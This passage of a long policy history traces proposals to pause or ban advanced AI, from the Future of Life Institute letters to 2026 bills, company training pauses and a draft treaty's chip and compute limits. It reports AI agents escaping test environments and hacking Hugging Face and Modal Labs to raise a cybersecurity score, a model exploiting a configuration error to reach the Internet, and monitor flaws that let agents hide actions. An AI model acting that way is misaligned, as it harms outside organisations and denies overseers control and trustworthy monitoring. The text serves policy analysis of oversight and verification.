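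Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. This was close to what McGinnis had proposed, except that the money came from Musk rather than the government. In July 2015 the institute published another letter, which did seek a prohibition, but only on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The letter supported continuing AI research in general and expressed concern that such weapons would turn the public against it.

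The institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017, the third meeting there in this history. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. Under these principles, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and people should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The principle closest to Joy's concerns is that systems that can improve or copy themselves very rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

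Unlike the Foresight Institute's rule for nanomachines, the Asilomar principles permit self-improving and self-copying AI if somebody controls it, but they don't specify the controls or who would check them. The 90 percent rule made such wording likely, since many of the participants worked on advanced AI and were very unlikely to vote to close their own projects. Signing the principles committed them to almost nothing. The California legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

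In an early test of restraint, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. In August two graduate students at Brown University released a copy trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. At that price, McGinnis's remark about the garage was nearly right, but training a copy of a leading model in 2026 costs far more than two students could pay.

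## From a six-month pause to calls for prohibition, 2023–2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two students had copied GPT-2 for about $50,000, but Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Only a few companies could afford to compete with it, so anyone who wanted to stop the development of more powerful models needed to persuade only those companies. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter and the 2017 Asilomar principles, tried to persuade them within weeks.

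### Six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

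Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell signed the letter, according to The Decoder. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio, the institute's founder and one of the most cited researchers in the field, had signed too. In 2009 the AAAI panel had thought that such warnings came from outside AI, but now they were also coming from AI researchers.

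It is unclear exactly what the letter would have stopped. It covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the institute wrote of "larger" ones in the FAQs. Within about two years, developers had models that were probably much smaller than GPT-4 and did better on most tests, so a company could have kept to one version of the limit while breaking the other. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so its rivals couldn't know where the limit lay.

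Critics attacked the letter from opposite sides. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, and several colleagues objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

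Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI was therefore close to doing what the letter asked, but it would not promise to. A promise would have bound the company even if a competitor had pulled ahead. Musk incorporated his own AI company in the same month as the letter.

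No pause took place, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

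He is probably right about laboratory work. But the letter also asked for shared rules and outside audits, which did not require better models to study. The biologists at Asilomar wrote their rules with hardly any data on the risks. They did so before any company had a product to protect, whereas by 2026 the AI companies had products worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

### A prohibition with two conditions

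In October 2025 the institute called for a broader restriction with no fixed end date. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes the statement, which would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They ranged from Bengio and Wozniak to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

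The 2025 statement was easier to sign than the 2023 letter. In the letter, the institute had asked companies to stop their next training run, whereas the statement concerns a machine that nobody had built and does not cover the models that might lead to one. A company could agree with the whole statement and continue as before because, as Vernor Vinge's argument implied, nobody knows in advance which step is the last safe one.

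Russell, who signed again, said that this was not a ban, or even a moratorium, in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. The proposal partly resembles drug regulation, which requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. But a drug company knows which agency will decide and what trials the agency expects. The statement doesn't specify who would judge safety or by what test, so a developer that wanted to comply would not know how.

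"Broad scientific consensus" is the harder condition to define. Somebody would have to choose the scientists and decide how much dissent to tolerate. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from lifting the prohibition, but a panel without them would lose much of its expertise. The institute required 90 percent support for each of its Asilomar principles in 2017 but gave no figure this time. Under a 90 percent rule, 11 doubters on a panel of 100 could keep the prohibition in place.

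The panel would also have little direct evidence. It could study weaker systems and theory, but the only conclusive test of whether people can control a superintelligence is to build one. As with mirror bacteria, a reasonable panel might never be satisfied.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's polling of Americans found 64 percent agreement with its position and 5 percent support for the status quo. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a forum post by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. On that view, a majority in one country isn't enough. But if every large country has to agree, any one of them can withhold the benefits from all the others.

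The prohibition could start despite these gaps, but they make it hard to lift. That is an advantage to someone who fears extinction, but it matters much more to someone who is ill and hopes, as Amodei does, that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years.

### The employees and Amodei

The demands became more urgent in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the Internet. They had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

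A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". By then Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter as companies, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

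The letter's proposal would not forbid anything, which helps explain why so many people with careers in AI could sign it. The proposal was still useful because inspectors, monitoring equipment and agreed procedures take years to prepare, and a government that waited for an emergency would have none of them.

Amodei went further in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which is the start of Good's intelligence explosion, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the Internet. He proposed three steps:

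1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

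Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models more reliable.

His second essay, published on 30 November, turned this into principles for a law, which Mynavi News summarises in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a leading model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to accept audits and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. After a large advance, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.

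The waiting period is the most original part. If every model must wait 90 days before it helps to build its successor, there can be at most four generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself allows 26. A short wait hardly matters while each generation takes months, but it would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, when machines might otherwise produce a new generation every week.

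There are two ways around the rule. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so work on the next one would slow but not stop. Because the rule would apply only to large advances, a developer could also make a series of small ones, each below the threshold, which is how Bill Joy expected dangerous technologies to arrive.

### The two bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, presented his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping to write it.

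ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously harm British security because it can overpower, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A machine that surpassed every mathematician would be legal if it could do none of this. The bill could prohibit an uploaded mind, if anyone ever made one, because its definition of AI includes any system that adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify.

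Nobody can safely test whether a machine could defeat an army. The draft therefore also controls three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources.** These are measurable ingredients, starting with computing capacity. The main suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as they know, why.
- **Skills.** The first four are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
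- **Accelerants.** These are research goals that would bring superintelligence much closer. The first is automating AI research, which would be a crime in itself.

Under the draft, an individual who set out to develop superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the destruction of forfeited models, data and equipment unless it needed them as evidence. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction. This closes a gap in Joy's plan, because the ordinary business venture he worried about could be guilty without breaking any oath. The draft would also give whistleblowers, whom Joy had only encouraged, anonymous channels and protection from retaliation.

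The draft's controls reach well beyond superintelligence, because deliberately making a "material improvement" in one of the listed skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. For example, a company might train a model to break into its customers' systems without human help, so that they can repair the weak points before criminals find them. This is dual-use research, since the same skill works on systems whose owners never agreed. The company would risk prosecution, and its good purpose would be no defence.

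The draft may be too weak on automated research. An AI system breaks the rule only if it shapes the research and no person has specified or approved its plans before each important stage. The draft says that nominal human involvement doesn't count for hacking and the other skills, but it has no such wording for research, so a company might comply by paying someone to approve whatever the machine proposed.

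Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the American bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a way to review models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

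The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition sets a surprisingly low bar, because it doesn't specify whether the human is an average person or an expert, and today's best models already outdo the average person at a broad range of tasks. A court could conclude that the law banned products already on sale. The sponsors need a higher bar if they want to ban only machines that don't exist yet.

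PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants a simpler rule, a worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This proposal avoids having to define superintelligence, but as with the 2025 statement, it would be difficult to decide when to lift the moratorium.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | When the limit would end |
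|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No limit to end |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Using a much improved model to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and training or releasing models with inadequate safeguards | After the wait, or when the safeguards are adequate |
| Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | Superintelligence, automated AI research, and deliberate gains in hacking and other listed skills | When Parliament repeals it |
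| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development during a pause | Never for the ban, and when the new agency is ready for the pause |
| PauseAI's moratorium | Training the most powerful general systems | When they are safe and under democratic control |

Neither bill is likely to pass. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support Sobel's bill, and that the government did not consider it the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament had listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment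 Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out. Sobel hoped his bill would force the government to reckon with the danger. The American bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the companies did

While politicians argued, the companies stopped some of their own work. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August the company announced a further slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path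 to Astra* (2026), the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The next pause came less than three weeks after that release. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the Internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off Internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

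The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

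After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the models connected to the Internet. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

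In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from that month until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its behaviour. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Smaller research projects continued, and the company said it would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready in January.

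| Company and date (2026) | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

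An anonymous blogger asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the last of these pauses had happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger still believed that the company had delayed something, because its share prospectus in October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A prospectus is therefore better evidence than a press release, but this check works only for companies that are selling shares. The blogger also noted that Anthropic had released new models in September and again ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, so the delay did not hold back anything it could have sold that autumn.

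Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though the company itself would make that decision.

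The companies stopped work voluntarily, which is more than McGinnis or Max More would have predicted, but their record is much weaker than that of the biologists in 1974. The biologists all stopped together for seven months, on published terms. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone, usually to repair a fault that threatened the company itself, and each decided when to start again. Rivals kept going in the meantime, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of OpenAI's 11-day pause. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off holding back but each has reason to go ahead whatever the other does. Anthropic's revised policy openly follows that reasoning. It promises a pause only when the company is well ahead, so it doesn't cover a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

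### Opponents of a slowdown

President Trump rejected slowing AI. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, and many people who dislike his manner share his worry that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't.

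He was willing to endorse voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board. It has no legal force and sets no limit on what the companies may build.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position has some merit, because a company knows its own models better than a regulator does, and delaying one faulty product does society much less harm than delaying every product. But it relies on every company noticing the danger in time. OpenAI did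 not notice until its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its tests.

Other opponents think superintelligence is too remote to need a law. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in the spring of 2026, experts who expected human-level AI this century gave a median forecast of 2050, though the institute thinks its experts have been underestimating recent progress. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that restricting it to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and leave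 everyone else less able to cope with accidents.

If LeCun is right, a law against superintelligence alone would do little harm, because it would forbid something that nobody can build. The harm would come from the other restrictions in the bills, which are meant to stop superintelligence early. A company could lose years of useful work to the American pause or the British restrictions on hacking skills, while the public would gain very little protection. Sceptics therefore have a much stronger case against these bills than against the 2025 statement.

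### Objections that pacing is too weak

Many campaigners think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that careful work can make today's systems reasonably safe, but he calls Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei hopes that by leading the field and behaving responsibly, Anthropic will draw its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz replies that its lead also draws them into a race to superintelligence.

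ControlAI's draft reflects this disagreement. ControlAI considers building a superintelligence a crime even if the developer is careful, so a court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would have to give credit for precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not for those meant to manage its risks. Nearly everything Amodei wants companies to do with the extra time falls into the second group.

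The choice between pacing and prohibition depends mainly on whether research can make a superintelligence safe within a few years. If it can, a delay of a year or two might be enough, and a prohibition would needlessly keep people from cures. Otherwise, pacing only postpones the disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making its models behave as intended, has put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Pacing is a modest response to a risk of that size. Amodei argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would then build AI first.

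After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call an AI dialogue. The same week, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

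Burnham, who had refused to support Sobel's bill, took up part of its international programme on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to improving itself without human direction and that nations must "draw a line in the sand". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four guardrails: people should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check on them, and AI should serve the public good. He wants the G20 countries to agree on these in a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Amodei had feared that a swarm of agents might become able to take over much of the Internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends about two months before the planned agreement.

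## Could a halt to AI research be checked and enforced? Designs from 2023 to 2026

Bill Joy wanted inspectors to visit laboratories and search computer files, but he gave few details. The campaigners who called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025 did not explain how it would be checked or enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published the following month, contains a draft treaty with fifteen articles and a long commentary. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want a halt that could last for decades.

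The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft restricts the two main ingredients of AI progress, computing power and better algorithms. It treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build a superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work.

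### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

The chips needed for advanced AI are nearly as scarce as uranium, though Joy had thought dangerous research would need nothing that scarce. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm. Inspectors could count new chips at a handful of factories and track them to their buyers.

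A large data centre is also hard to hide. The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect its substation, transmission lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

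An algorithm has no physical infrastructure, such as a power line, for inspectors to look for. It fits in a short paper or a few pages of code, and people can copy it for free. Researchers need computing power to test an algorithm, but often not much. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

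Chips are still only fairly easy to control. China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Counting chips at the factory would miss these, because they left years ago.

### The limits on chips and training

The draft treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A larger cluster outside such a site would break the treaty whatever its owner used it for. The Acheson–Lilienthal report took the same approach in 1946, when it proposed that merely having a national enrichment plant should be a violation.

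Owners of large data centres could leave their chips in place and admit inspectors. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them over a network. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

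The draft also limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
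| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine. Older models have a separate limit because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are public and nobody can recall them, but a government might still stop people from improving them substantially.

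These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict a new model's abilities from its size.

The limit on chips and the limits on training fit together. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take them

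10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

and reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years. The same sum for other clusters shows where the danger lies.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
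| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

A company with 100,000 chips could break the ban in an afternoon, so yearly inspections would be useless and such a site would need constant monitoring. The last column, taken from the treaty's appendix, conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Under the appendix's timeline, registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year. This delay matters less because a 16-chip cluster would need those two years to reach the banned level.

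The smuggled chips are a more serious problem. Even if the low estimate is right, someone who gathered them all in one place could build a cluster of the size in the top row, but it would be large enough to be visible in satellite images.

### Checking what a chip is doing

Knowing where the chips are isn't enough to check a halt, because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power is much more dual-use than the materials for a bomb, so a treaty that simply switched off the chips would be extremely expensive.

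In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of its training. It works roughly as follows.

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps its code, its data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips and read their fingerprints.
4. They rerun short stretches of the declared training. If the results don't match the fingerprints, the developer has some explaining to do.

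The draft treaty's methods include rerunning declared work, installing cameras, stationing resident inspectors, and measuring power, heat and network traffic. Another method is to limit the cables between chips. Current training methods require chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections could still answer customers' questions but couldn't train a large model.

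Researchers disagree about which methods to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five use tamper-proof cameras and four use mechanisms built into the chips, but only one would gather chips into monitored sites. Scher and colleagues think gathering the chips is necessary for now, because an inspector can't trust a remote signal from a chip whose location is unknown.

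Much of the technology is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports laboratory measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and unrelated work. In some tests, the chip was training a model when its operator had declared that it was doing inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a device that would record an AI cluster's traffic for inspectors to check later, but so far it is a schematic design. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) found only a small group of engineers working on such tools.

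Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risk for the US government, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt does not exist today. Scher and colleagues partly agree: they expect secure controls inside chips to take two to five years to develop, and would rely on inspectors at the site until then. A data centre would have to shut down if inspectors couldn't tell what it was doing. This would be crude and costly for its customers, but it would need no new technology, because anyone can check that a building is using no power.

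In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different solution, a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training needs certain operations that these chips would restrict. Older chips would gradually go out of use. Like Merkle's broadcast architecture for nanomachines, the proposal takes the dangerous ability out of the device, which leaves inspectors much less to check.

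The hardwired pause would do little at first, however, because the world would still have all of today's training chips, and somebody would have to watch them for years until they were gone. In their Mint article, three of the researchers accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer, but argue that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That is true with today's algorithms, and they add that the length of the pause would depend partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

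### How a fixed limit erodes

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer may use, but developers also learn to get more from each operation. If algorithms become g times more efficient every year, after t years a fixed cap C allows a model as capable as one that would have needed C × gᵗ at the start. After three years, that is 27C if g is 3 and 216C if g is 6. Under the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a compliant developer could by then match a model that would originally have needed 9 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 in the first case and 72 times in the second.

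Nobody knows g precisely. Scher and colleagues use 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 by one method and 9 by another, with a range of 3 to 40 for the second.

The calculation behind the estimate of 6 helps explain why the range is so wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one capability score. At a fixed level of computing, the score rose by 0.297 a year. Multiplying the computing by e (about 2.7) raised it by 0.168. One year of better algorithms was therefore worth 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications, so g is e^1.77, or about 6. Because the effect of computing appears in the exponent, a modest error in it can change g by a large amount. If the true effect were 0.084 instead of 0.168, g would be about 34.

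| Yearly gain g | What a fixed cap C allows after three years | The cap that would hold capability steady after three years | Time until the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8C | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 years |
| 3 | 27C | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2½ years |
| 6 | 216C | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1½ years |
| 9 | 729C | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 15 months |
| 40 | 64,000C | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 9 months |

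A regulator could keep up for a while by lowering the cap. At g = 6, however, the cap would have to fall below 10²² FLOP within three years, and the draft requires no permission below that level. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

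The averages may also mislead, because progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also finds that gains were much smaller in small models than in large ones, so a halt to large training runs might by itself slow the erosion. But even if a regulator cut the cap to a third of its level each year, a new advance as large as the transformer could suddenly leave the cap about two years behind. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Executive Council has to approve.

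This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computing. Scher guesses that a credible legal ban would cut the effort spent on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its present level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress fell with it, a decade under the ban would bring as much progress as one year does now. At g = 3, the cap would then allow 3C after ten years instead of about 59,000C. He calls his figure speculative, and progress might well fall by less than effort, because a small number of very good researchers make many of the discoveries. Still, even a research ban that some people evaded would keep the cap effective far longer than having no ban.

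### The research ban and 28 ways to check it

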